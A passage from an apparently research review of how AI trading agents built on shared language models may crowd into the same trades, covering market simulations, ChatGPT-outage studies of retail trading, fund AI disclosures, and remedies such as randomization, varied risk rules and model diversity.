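| Five different investor personas | 4% | 100% |
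| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the three models made almost no difference because they all sell on the headline. Spreading out the agents' decisions worked better, though 600 agents with different cycles still crashed the market in 97% of runs. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a 2026 paper that models automated investment advice, also found that using different providers didn't reduce simultaneous selling, while making the automated rules less synchronized did.

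Agents can also make a crash worse without any false news. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its holding had already lost money. When an outside seller started a crash, 400 agents with this habit deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna's agents didn't deepen it, because Luna never sold on price changes alone. Here, a mixture of models limited the fall to 12.8%.

### Which safeguards worked

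Wang and Saxena tested four safeguards. An order freeze stops agents from trading for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for the model to respond. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%, and also caps its holding. A source check prevents agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. The fourth was the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

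| Safeguard | Fake headline | Large outside sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The order freeze worked in all three cases, but the source check worked only against false news. The exchange pause never started after the fake headline in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because it compares the price with its average over the past five minutes, and that average was falling too.

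The loss limit helped because it made agents stop trading but did not sell their shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with an ordinary stop-loss, which sells once a loss reaches 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of selling pushed more agents past their limits.

The order freeze also interrupted trading when nothing was wrong, about 0.6 times an hour with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents. Its success depends on the informed buyers, who always know what the share is worth and never leave the market. In a real panic, such buyers might stop buying, and the freeze would then do less to bring the price back.

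### A freight market that pushes back

Crowding can fade when the crowded option becomes expensive or runs out. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), who also ran the two-road traffic game, simulated a trucking market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. In the simulation, 50 agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first one with enough space. If all three were full, the load wasn't shipped. Carriers that received more requests than they could handle raised their prices for the next day.

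In each run, the most popular carrier on the first day was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents. The three most popular carriers together received 79% of first choices on average. These agents were copies of GPT-5.4 mini, but Claude and Gemini agents had the same favorite when Ezaki and colleagues gave them the same set of carriers. The agents hadn't seen any past results, so this crowding came entirely from shared preferences.

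Most of the crowding faded within a week. The top three carriers' share settled at about 42%, compared with 18% for random choices. In one run, the original favorite's price reached the maximum allowed within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

To separate the effects of price and capacity, Ezaki and colleagues slowed price changes to half and a fifth of their normal speed. The favorite lost customers more slowly, but by day 30 its share was about the same at every speed. So limited capacity was enough to spread out demand, and price changes mainly sped this up. As demand spread out, however, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and the shippers' gains from trade halved.

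The crowding faded more in some markets than in others. Across different sets of carriers and loads, the top three carriers' final share ranged from about 31% to 69%. About three quarters of this variation came from the market the agents faced. Showing the agents each carrier's true reliability instead of customer ratings made no detectable difference.

Showing how much space each carrier had left that day worked much better. It cut the top three carriers' final share by about a third, to 29%, and doubled the shippers' gains. It prevented much of the initial crowding because agents could see a carrier filling up before they chose it. Splitting the agents evenly between GPT, Claude and Gemini had no clear effect.

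All the agents used nearly the same prompt and differed mainly in whether they put cost, reliability or something else first. Ezaki and colleagues therefore regard the first-day crowding as an upper limit. If firms designed their own agents, the agents would probably make the same choice less often.

### Why the results point in different directions

The freight market is the closest of these simulations to the Minority Game, because an agent gains by choosing a carrier that others have overlooked. Agents can tell from a rejected load or a higher price that their choice was too popular, which gives them a reason to change it. In the traffic game, copies had a similar incentive and still crowded onto one road. The freight agents had more ways to spread out because they had 20 carriers to choose from instead of two roads, had different priorities, and could turn to a second or third choice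 when the first was full.

Other markets reward agents for agreeing. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds and paid them for accuracy. The forecasts also determined the price:

price = (average forecast for the next round + 3)/1.05.

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's underlying value. But if all six keep forecasting 100, the price is about 98, so their forecasts are only about 2 too high and they earn about 93% of the maximum. An agent can earn money by forecasting the underlying value only if enough others do the same. If one agent forecasts 60 while the other five forecast 100, the price is about 92 and that agent earns nothing.

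Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models. Some settled on a price of 60, and others produced bubbles, defined as at least three rounds in a row with a price above 300. Advanced models that kept the price stable among themselves began to follow trends when they played against trend followers. Unlike agents in the Minority Game, they learned to join a crowd, which could earn them more money but also make prices more volatile.

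Even with the same model, prices behave differently depending on whether high forecasts raise or lower them. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in both kinds of market. When high forecasts lowered the price, it overshot equilibrium in both directions but settled quickly. The price approached equilibrium more slowly when high forecasts raised it.

These incentives matter only if agents respond to them. Wang and Saxena's agents can't learn from a loss, because their selling probabilities are fixed. Hansen and Lee made their experimental currency worthless in one version and worth a million pounds per unit in another, and the models' trading changed little. Models that don't respond to rewards could crowd even where crowding lowers their payoff, and could fail to follow others where doing so is profitable.

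### None of these simulations tests α

None of these studies can show whether language-model traders have an efficiency transition like the one in the Minority Game. That would require varying the number of public histories separately from the number of traders, and letting traders change their strategies in response to results.

Ross and colleagues varied the share of model traders but kept the population size fixed, and they describe varying the size as a test still to be done. Their price rule also divides net orders by the number of traders, so doubling a population of identical traders would leave the price unchanged. Hansen and Lee lengthened the public record by extending their game from 8 to 20 trading periods, and the models still didn't herd. But only one agent traded at a time, so the agents couldn't crowd into the same round.

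Two of the simulations have sharp changes that could look like the minority game's transition. In Wang and Saxena's market, crashes go from rare to certain as the number of agents rises from 100 to 300. The threshold depends on how much selling the buyers can absorb. Markets two, five and ten times as deep crashed in at most 24% of runs with 200 agents per unit of depth, and in at least 96% with 300. Neither public histories nor learning plays a part in these crashes.

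In the freight market, crowding among GPT agents rose steeply when each agent could choose from 15 carriers instead of 10. Longer lists overlap more, so more agents see the same favorite. When Ezaki and colleagues replayed the first day's choices without market feedback, the top three carriers' share still rose from 44% with three carriers on each list to 80% with all 20. Claude agents given the same lists showed no such rise over the month. List length changes how many options agents have, but α depends on how many past situations they can tell apart.

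## Is there evidence of such crowding in real markets?

Some evidence suggests that people who consult the same chatbot trade more alike, but no study has yet shown AI agents on one base model crowding a real market. The most direct evidence comes from ChatGPT outages, when many investors lose access to the same chatbot at once. During outages, trading falls and share prices move together less. However, investment funds whose managers report using AI don't seem to have more similar returns than other funds.

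### Funds that failed together in 2007

Traders can crowd without using language models. In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models lost heavily for three days, while the US market as a whole showed little sign of trouble. Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, argue that one or more funds probably sold a large portfolio quickly. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar positions, which then cut their own positions and deepened the losses. This self-reinforcing sell-off differs from the kind of crowding the Minority Game describes.

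The funds had built their models separately, yet ended up in many of the same trades. Firms that use AI could also make similar trades without sharing a model, because they read the same news or follow the same investment style. To isolate the effect of a shared model, researchers need an event that changes access to the model but little else in the market, such as an unexpected outage.

### What happens when ChatGPT stops working

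Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Their university, SMU in Singapore, puts the drop at roughly 6% of average volume on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The effect was stronger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, which suggests investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. It was also stronger for companies whose shareholders included many institutions that trade frequently, so some of the users were probably professionals.

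Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines whether ChatGPT also makes small investors trade alike. The study covers 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped US trading hours and lasted about 101 minutes on average. For each share, it compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day over the previous five trading days. The data contain about 1.56 million such intervals for 2,340 shares. The causes OpenAI disclosed, such as software bugs and power failures, had no plausible link to the stock market.

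| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Effect of a trade on the price | −15% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices actually paid | −4.4% |
| Volatility within five-minute intervals | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared across an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared across the market | −27.5% |

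Shares also moved together less during the outages. Within industries, the strongest common pattern explained 20.8% of the variation in five-minute returns on normal days and 14.1% during outages. Across the whole market, the figures were 17.0% and 11.4%. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT acts as a "belief homogenizer", turning separate mistakes that would cancel out into a shared mistake that doesn't. The same arithmetic produces the risk floor that Ross and colleagues calculated for simulated traders.

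The market-wide effects look large for outages that reduced retail volume by less than 6%. They also depend on only 21 events, so a few unusually calm days could lower the estimate of market volatility for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The drop in retail trading remained when Xiaoxue He removed four outages near major economic announcements. When the study treated the day before each outage as the outage day, retail trading showed no significant change.

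### Did investors take the same side?

Order imbalance, the measure closest to the Minority Game's net vote, doesn't show crowding. It is the number of retail purchases minus retail sales, as a share of all retail trades. If ChatGPT made investors choose the same side more often, the imbalance should be larger, in either direction, when ChatGPT is working than when it is down. Xiaoxue He found no significant difference in its size.

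The imbalance did fluctuate more from one interval to the next during outages. Xiaoxue He reads this as evidence that ChatGPT coordinates investors, because shared advice would reduce the back-and-forth caused by private disagreements. But in the Minority Game, stronger correlation between agents makes the net vote swing more. Shared advice could produce a steady imbalance if it kept favoring the same side, but then trading should also have been more one-sided on normal days than during outages, and it wasn't.

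Part of the extra fluctuation may come from having fewer trades. If investors bought and sold at random, a fall from 65 trades per interval to 61 would raise the standard deviation of the imbalance from about 0.124 to 0.128, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the study uses the same scale, the fall in trades accounts for about two thirds of the reported increase of 0.006.

The study's other evidence of agreement is less direct. Three measures of disagreement rose during ChatGPT outages, but all three are based on unusually heavy trading, which can have other causes. Order imbalances for shares in the same industry moved together more when ChatGPT was working, but there was no significant difference across the market as a whole.

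ChatGPT may have changed how investors respond to price moves. Small investors normally have a slight tendency to sell after prices rise overnight and buy after they fall. During ChatGPT outages, this tendency was several times as strong. If ChatGPT discourages such contrarian trades, it removes orders that would dampen price swings. That would make the market less like a minority game, even if investors didn't all trade in the same direction.

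### Shared mistakes or shared information?

An outage takes away both a source of advice that many investors share and a source of information, and either loss can have the same immediate effects. Suppose a company announces weak sales that justify a fall in its share price from $100 to $95. Thousands of people ask ChatGPT what the news means, and many of them sell. If the advice is sound, the price falls to $95 and stays there. If the advice exaggerates the problem, the price falls to $90 and later recovers to $95. An outage would reduce selling and volatility on the first day in either case.

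Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that trades moved prices less and returns varied less during outages, but they attribute this to a loss of informed trading. Dealers change their prices more when they suspect that traders know something they don't, so a market with fewer informed investors can look calmer and cheaper to trade in. They also found that trading assisted by generative AI made share prices more informative in the long run.

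Two other studies support the view that outages remove useful information. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices absorbed information more slowly during ChatGPT outages. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds earned higher returns by using generative AI, while other funds saw no significant gain. It uses outages to test whether the AI caused the higher returns.

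Later price moves can help show whether traders were acting on information or overreacting. On normal days, heavy retail selling predicted a further fall in prices over the next 5 to 15 minutes, then a recovery three to five days later. This suggests that the sellers overreacted. In the Minority Game's terms, they lost by joining a crowd that sold before prices recovered.

The evidence that ChatGPT causes this overreaction is weaker. The recovery seemed to disappear after outages, but the difference was only marginally significant at three days and not significant at five. In results Xiaoxue He presented in June 2026, heavy retail buying during outages predicted significantly lower returns over the next three days than heavy retail buying on normal days did. If lower returns after heavy buying are a sign of overreaction, buyers overreacted more without ChatGPT. The March 2026 draft reports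 no significant effect of outages on buying. It focuses on selling, on the ground that people can usually sell only shares they already own, so their sales depend more on how they interpret news.

The effect on selling was smaller for companies with more recent news. Xiaoxue He suggests that ChatGPT gives users more varied answers when it has more material to draw on. That is plausible, but the study has no record of users' questions or ChatGPT's replies.

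Both effects may be real, with the balance changing over time. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* sets out a model in which wider use of language models brings both more information and more shared errors into trading, so market efficiency first rises and then falls. In the study's data, the gains peaked around October 2023, about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch. All eight outages that SMU described came before that date, while those in Xiaoxue He's study continued until the end of 2024. This difference in timing could explain why the two studies reached different conclusions, though the peak could have other causes, such as a change in who was using ChatGPT.

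### One model, no model or many models

Outage studies compare a market in which many people use one model with a market in which they temporarily can't. They don't test whether people would trade more independently if they used several models instead of one, which is the question about monoculture. An outage could lower correlation by removing AI advice altogether, and advice from five different models might have been just as correlated.

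Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) address this question more directly by studying what happens when language models disagree about a company. Trading volume rises, both overall and among retail investors, as one would expect if people acting on different advice trade with one another. But prices can take longer to reflect new information. Disagreement delays the first reaction to an earnings announcement for large companies, and for small ones it strengthens prices' tendency to keep drifting in the same direction afterwards. More varied advice may therefore reduce crowding while making prices less accurate for a time.

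Investors can also switch to another chatbot when ChatGPT is down, so Xiaoxue He argues that the results understate the effect of generative AI as a whole. LeCompte (2026), in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, describes a design that addresses switching more directly. Using data from March 2023 to November 2025, Lu, Xu and Vulicevic compare severe outages at a single provider with simultaneous outages at more than one of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They measure how share prices respond to news when an outage lasts beyond the market's close. This tests whether language models make prices more efficient, but daily returns can't show whether individual investors made the same trades.

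Ticong (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on 3 September 2026. Simultaneous outages give researchers a cleaner comparison because investors can't switch to another model as easily, but they are too rare to provide many observations.

A longer interruption, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, gave a different result. Xiaoxue He cites research by Even-Tov and colleagues that found the ban raised the correlation across holdings and made portfolios more volatile. This suggests that access to ChatGPT helped investors diversify. It doesn't rule out crowding, because investors can each hold a wider range of shares and still buy and sell them at the same time.

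All this research concerns people who decide whether to follow a chatbot's advice. They ask different questions, have different amounts of money and don't all act at once. AI agents that trade without human approval could act on a shared judgment much faster and more consistently. But they could also be less alike than ChatGPT's users if firms gave them different data and instructions. The outage studies therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on crowding among such agents.

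### Funds that say they use AI

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, looked for similar behaviour among professional investors. They searched the brochures of 1,067 US investment advisers for statements that the firm uses AI or machine learning to research or choose investments. They then compared pairs of funds whose advisers both said so with pairs where neither adviser did, adjusting for the funds' sizes and how many of the same shares they held.

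Returns were, if anything, less similar among the funds that disclosed AI use. The main comparison covers 601 of these funds and 1,422 others. If two of the others had a correlation of 0.60, the estimate implies about 0.50 for two funds that disclosed AI use. The 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.62, so the data are also consistent with no difference. According to Meng and Chen, separate research on hedge funds also found lower correlations among those that disclosed AI use, after removing a benchmark's influence.

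Similar returns over a year don't show whether funds sell together in a crisis, so Meng and Chen also measured how much funds sold the same stocks in three periods of market stress. For each fund, they calculated what proportion of the other funds in its group, weighted by size, had sold the stocks it held.

| Period | Extra overlap in sales among funds disclosing AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
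| March 2020 | 1.6 percentage points | −1.0 to 6.8 |
| August 2024 | 4.1 percentage points | −0.3 to 6.8 |
| April 2025 | 3.3 percentage points | −1.6 to 6.3 |

All three estimates point towards more selling in common, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero. ChatGPT didn't exist in March 2020, so a shared chatbot can't explain the first estimate. The study also applies the advisers' current disclosures to earlier years, when some advisers may not have used AI.

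The labels are uncertain. When Meng and Chen had another language model, Qwen3-235B, classify the same brochures by the same rule, its labels agreed only weakly with the original ones. With Qwen's labels, the lower correlation among funds disclosing AI became statistically significant. The disclosures also cover many kinds of machine learning, so two advisers that both mention AI may use entirely different systems. Funds that don't mention AI may still use it. The result therefore counts against a simple link between disclosing AI and moving together, but it doesn't test the effect of a shared base model.

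Funds' holdings have become more alike, but that isn't clear evidence of AI crowding either. Among 1,556 large US investment managers, the similarity between portfolios rose by 67% between 2013–14 and mid-2025. Without the ten largest stocks, the increase was only 13%. Much of the convergence therefore came from a few large companies taking up more of managers' portfolios, which can happen even if managers make no new decisions.

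### Why firms might converge on one model

In an earlier version of their paper, Meng and Chen treated growing similarity as support for a theory of how firms come to rely on the same AI. The November 2026 version, which replaces it, drops that claim. They keep a theoretical account of adoption only as an interpretation, and say the filings can't identify the mechanism. The earlier theory is still useful for showing how a monoculture could form even if nobody wants one.

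In the theory, each firm chooses between AI and human analysis. If a firm uses AI, its estimate of a share's value contains an error shared by all firms using AI and a separate error of its own. A firm switches to AI only if its expected gain exceeds its cost of switching, which varies from firm to firm.

A firm gains more from adopting AI as other firms adopt it too. If many firms trade on the same forecast, their trades help make it come true, so the AI looks more accurate. Similar traders also make it easier to buy and sell without moving the price. And a manager who does badly is less likely to be fired for following the consensus than for going against it.

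Let φ be the share of firms using AI, ΔU(φ) the gain from using it, and G(x) the share of firms whose switching cost is below x. Adoption is stable when

φ = G(ΔU(φ)).

Because the gain depends on φ, this equation can have several solutions. For example, the gain might be large enough for exactly 20% of firms to choose AI when 20% use it, and for 90% to choose it when 90% use it. Adoption could then stay at either level. If pressure to follow other managers increases, the lower level may disappear, and adoption then jumps to the higher one. The theory also assumes that human analysts lose skill as they rely on AI, which makes adoption harder to reverse.

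Firms could therefore gain by choosing the same model as their competitors, but then lose by making the same trades. Losses from crowding would discourage them from sharing a model only if they outweighed the benefits of conforming.

### How much trading depends on shared models?

In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that financial firms weren't yet using generative AI or AI agents in a way that would create a systemic risk. It added that the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly", according to Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That’s Terrifying* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion piece. The committee also asked regulators to do more work on AI agents in financial markets. Its November exercise on multiple agents, which Business Quarter reported, looked at possible risks rather than crowding that had already happened.

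The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also treats the danger as mainly potential. It says that dependence on the same AI providers and stronger correlations between markets could cause instability. It recommends monitoring both through regular surveys and reports from financial firms.

Those methods could miss traders outside regulated firms. The opinion piece's author, a hydrologist with no trading experience, used Claude Code to build an automated system for prediction markets in six days. According to figures from the analytics platform LayerHub, cited in Advisor Perspectives, AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, a large prediction market. That share doesn't show how much money the agents trade or which models they use. The author asserts that nearly all such systems depend on the same few models, but offers no count.

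ChatGPT received 77% of the traffic to 60 leading generative AI tools in April 2025, according to a study that Xiaoxue He cites. If trading followed the same pattern, the sum of the providers' squared shares, a measure of concentration, would be at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for a market split equally between two providers. But most people don't use ChatGPT to trade, and firms that build trading agents may choose models very differently from the general public.

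No one publishes which trading agents run on which base model. Without that information, researchers can't measure how large each group of copies is, how much money it controls or whether copies trade more alike than agents on different models. Meng and Chen say a direct test would need to record when each firm began using a system, which model it came from, which decisions it affected and when people overruled it.

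Researchers can already measure crowding if they can get the data. The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, for example, compares the share of a group's traders who are buying a stock with the share who are buying stocks in general, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. Like the volatility ratio, it tests whether traders are more one-sided than they would be if they chose independently. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied it, or any other market-level measure of herding, to live trading by AI agents.

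## What would reduce crowding, and would firms adopt it?

The most promising way to reduce crowding is to vary when and how AI agents act. In a simulation, this cut market-wide selling by more than half, while spreading the agents across more model providers made no measurable difference. Private randomness should help in theory, but models made little use of it when Chong and colleagues tested it. Firms may not adopt these remedies on their own, because competitors get part of the benefit and a firm often can't tell how crowded its choices are.

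### Tossing private coins

Copies that follow the same rule can make different choices if each sometimes ignores the rule and tosses a coin, much as random choice reduced waste in the thermal game. Chong and colleagues calculated how often they would have to toss the coin. As before, secondary agents choose the crowd's side with probability ½ + ε. Frontier agents make up a share f of the population and choose the opposite side with probability q.

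Suppose each frontier agent replaces its choice with a fair coin toss in a proportion r of rounds. Its average vote against the crowd shrinks from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1). Opposing the crowd pays only while the secondary agents outweigh the frontier agents, which requires

2ε(1 − f) > (1 − r)(2q − 1)f.

Solving for r gives the rate that frontier agents have to exceed:

r*(f) = 1 − 2ε(1 − f)/((2q − 1)f).

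If ε = 0.1, q = 0.8 and half the agents are frontier agents, the rate is 1 − 0.1/0.3, or about 0.67. Each frontier agent would have to toss a coin in two thirds of rounds. In a large population, frontier agents would then average about +0.2 points per round, compared with −0.6 if they never randomized. The required rate rises with their share:

| Share of frontier agents | Required rate of coin tosses | Frontier payoff just above that rate |
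|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | +0.47 |
| 50% | 67% | +0.20 |
| 75% | 89% | +0.07 |
| 90% | 96% | +0.02 |

When nearly everyone has the better model, its users avoid losses only by ignoring it almost all the time.

Tossing coins at a fixed rate doesn't solve the problem. If frontier agents tossed coins in two thirds of rounds, they would start to lose to secondary agents once their share reached 50%, instead of 25%. But their advantage below that point would be half as large. To choose the right rate, a firm would have to know how many competitors use its model, and no one publishes that number.

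Each firm would also be tempted to leave the randomizing to the others. In the 50% example, a single agent that stopped tossing coins while the rest continued would average +0.6 instead of +0.2. If many did the same, the frontier agents would again outweigh the crowd and lose.

Chong and colleagues tested the idea by adding a private random number between 0 and 1 to every agent's prompt. Agents could use the number however they liked or ignore it.

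| Frontier agents out of 11 | Correlation between them, without and with the number | Advantage, without and with the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | +0.11 and −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.24 and 0.01 | −0.02 and −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.22 and 0.21 | −0.04 and +0.03 |
| 6 | 0.25 and 0.09 | −0.33 and −0.24 |

The correlation fell sharply in two of the three groups, but no clear advantage returned. The smaller loss with six frontier agents comes from a single run. Chong and colleagues didn't test the number in the all-frontier population, where crowding was worst.

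The agents hardly used the random number to randomize their choices. The obvious way to use it is to choose side A if the number is below one half. Frontier agents' choices matched this rule 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so only about a sixth of their choices seem to have followed it. Secondary agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations but matched the rule only 52% of the time. The trial shows that giving a model a random number isn't enough to make it randomize. A program outside the model could randomly override its choice, but the firm would still have to pick the rate.

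### Using different models

Mixing models looks promising in one-shot tests. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, different models agreed far less often than copies of the same model did when differing was rewarded. But Ross and colleagues found that more capable models act more alike, which limits what mixing can achieve.

Saurabh Kohli puts a number on that limit in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, which models AI agents that manage people's investments. For a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is

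N_eff = 1/((1 − h)(x + (1 − x)H)).

H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, x is the share of the variation between models' views that comes from causes common to all providers, and h is the share of the variation in advice that comes from each client's own circumstances.

Kohli assumes that h is 0.4 and takes x = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' measurements. In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. With these values, millions of clients are equivalent to 2.0 independent investors. Ten equally popular providers would raise the figure to about 3.1, and adding more providers could not raise it above 3.5. If the models had nothing in common (x = 0), the figure would be 2.5 with the September 2026 market shares and about 17 with ten equally popular providers.

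Firms can also give the same model different information. Ballestero and colleagues illustrate this with two employers whose AI agents can read either CVs or cover letters. The sources are equally informative, and their errors are independent. If the agents read different sources, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive, compared with 69% if they read the same one. The employers still need a way to decide who reads what. If each picks a source by coin toss, they pick the same one half the time, and the average is about 71%.

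### Varying the automatic rules

Kohli also simulated a market to compare several remedies. The agents are programmed with rules, not language models. They trade 20 US shares, whose underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market. Each agent adjusts a client's portfolio according to its view of the shares, then checks the portfolio's risk every day. Half the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes volatile, and 30% of all agents halve their holdings after a loss of more than 15%.

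The main measure is the size of the five-day market fall, caused by the agents' own trading, that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. It was about 1.4% in the main version. The table shows how each remedy changed this figure and clients' risk-adjusted yearly returns.

| Remedy | Change in the market fall | Change in clients' returns (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No change | +0.03 |
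| More advice tailored to each client | +6% | +0.41 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's view | +12% | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Different settings for the risk rules | −52% | −0.02 |
| A cap on agents' trading on busy days | −35% | 0.00 |
| The spread trades, varied settings and cap combined | −63% | +0.36 |

The combined remedy reduced the fall by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. Its effect on clients' returns varied too much to show a gain, so it is safer to conclude that it had no measurable cost. Random noise was the most expensive remedy because it made agents trade constantly, turning over clients' portfolios about 11 times a year instead of about once.

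Mixing providers failed because agents' views mostly move money from one share to another. If every agent prefers the same share, its price rises and others fall, but the market as a whole changes little. The risk rules, however, make agents sell everything at once. Using different settings worked best for agents that react to volatility, while spreading trades out worked best for those that react to losses.

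This result follows partly from the design. An agent's risk rules don't depend on its provider, so changing providers can't make the rules less alike. If firms asked the same language model to write their risk rules or decide when to sell, the choice of provider could matter more. However, mixing models also barely reduced crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation, where language models decided when to sell.

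Kohli concludes that model diversity helps with crowding in individual shares, but the benefit was small in the simulation. Spreading agents across more providers reduced this crowding by about 5% when agents acted strongly on their views, and made no measurable difference in the main version of the simulation. Tailoring the advice more closely reduced it by about 10% to 15%.

Having more providers helped when only one of them received false information. A false signal lowered the market by 1.05% when it went to a provider with 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it went to one of ten equal providers. When the signal reached every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference.

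Kohli applied each remedy to all the agents at once, so the results don't show what a firm would gain if it adopted a remedy and its competitors didn't. In a sell-off, a firm that spreads its sales over five days could get worse prices than competitors who sell immediately. A large investment platform has more reason to act, since its own clients suffer when its agents all sell together. It could give those agents different settings without an agreement with anyone else.

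### Why firms might still choose the same model

Each firm may gain by choosing a shared model, even if all of them end up worse off when they all choose it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

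The following example applies their rules to invented numbers. One of three candidates is a star worth 1, and the other two are worth 0. A firm's own ranking puts the star first 50% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. Otherwise, the star is equally likely to come second or third. Each firm's expected gain is:

| | Competitor uses its own ranking | Competitor uses the algorithm |
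|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 0.406 | 0.375 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.475 | 0.400 |

A firm gains more from using the algorithm than from using its own ranking, whatever its competitor does. Both firms therefore use the algorithm and get 0.400 each, less than the 0.406 each would get if both used their own rankings.

They lose because the firm that hires second gets no new opinion of the candidates. With separate rankings, it can correct the first firm's mistake, and it hires the star 31% of the time. With a shared ranking, it hires the star only when the ranking puts the star second, which happens 20% of the time.

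In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm puts the star first between about 56% and 62.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm would rather keep its own ranking. Above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists however accurate the firms' own rankings are, as long as two conditions hold. First, a firm must do better when the competitor that hires before it is less accurate. Second, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second.

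The general idea also applies to anti-coordination, because a firm choosing a model considers its own gain and not the crowding it causes. In the hiring example, a firm that abandons the algorithm does worse, but in the Minority Game a large group of copies loses to the other players, so a firm in that group has a reason to switch models. When frontier agents were the majority in Chong and colleagues' experiment, a firm running one could have noticed this and might have switched to the weaker model.

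### How large the loss can be

In the hiring model, firms lose at most half of the value they could have obtained when they share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) proves that the best possible outcome never has more than twice the total value of the worst Nash equilibrium, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) In the example above, the best outcome is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own ranking. That gives a total of 0.85, only about 6% more than the 0.80 they get by sharing.

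The proof starts with the candidates each firm would hire in the best outcome. If firms earlier in the order have already hired candidates who account for at least half of the total value at equilibrium, then the equilibrium achieves at least half the best total. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when the firms' turns come, and each firm could expect to get its part by switching to the ranking it would use in the best outcome. Since no firm gains by switching at equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

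The limit of 2 can't be lowered. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a case with two valuable candidates, worth 1 and almost 1, among a huge number of worthless ones. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first but orders the rest at random. Another puts both valuable candidates near the top, but not necessarily first. When there are many firms, they may all choose the first ranking and then almost always miss the second valuable candidate.

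The proof requires every ranking to be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever they appear on the list. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. If a ranking can be up to twice as likely to reverse a pair as to order it correctly, the limit rises from 2 to 5. Shared models with strong biases could therefore do more damage than the main result implies.

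The bound doesn't apply to the Minority Game. In the hiring model, a firm whose first choice has been taken can hire someone else, but in the Minority Game an agent on the crowded side loses. The bound also assumes that no one can gain by changing strategy. That assumption fails if 101 copies all choose the same side, because any one of them could win by switching. Nobody wins in that case, although 50 could have. The warned agents in Ezaki and colleagues' traffic game were in a similar position.

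### Showing firms where the crowd is

A hiring model closer to the Minority Game suggests that firms could share an algorithm and still avoid one another. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025), all firms see the same score for each applicant, the probability that the applicant will pass an interview. Firms simultaneously choose whom to interview, and each can interview only a limited share of applicants.

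If an applicant gets several offers, they accept one at random. Suppose three firms interview someone with a score of 0.9, and their interviews always give the same result. Each firm then has a 0.9/3 = 30% chance of hiring that person. If only one firm interviews someone with a score of 0.5, it has a 50% chance, so it does better by choosing the weaker applicant.

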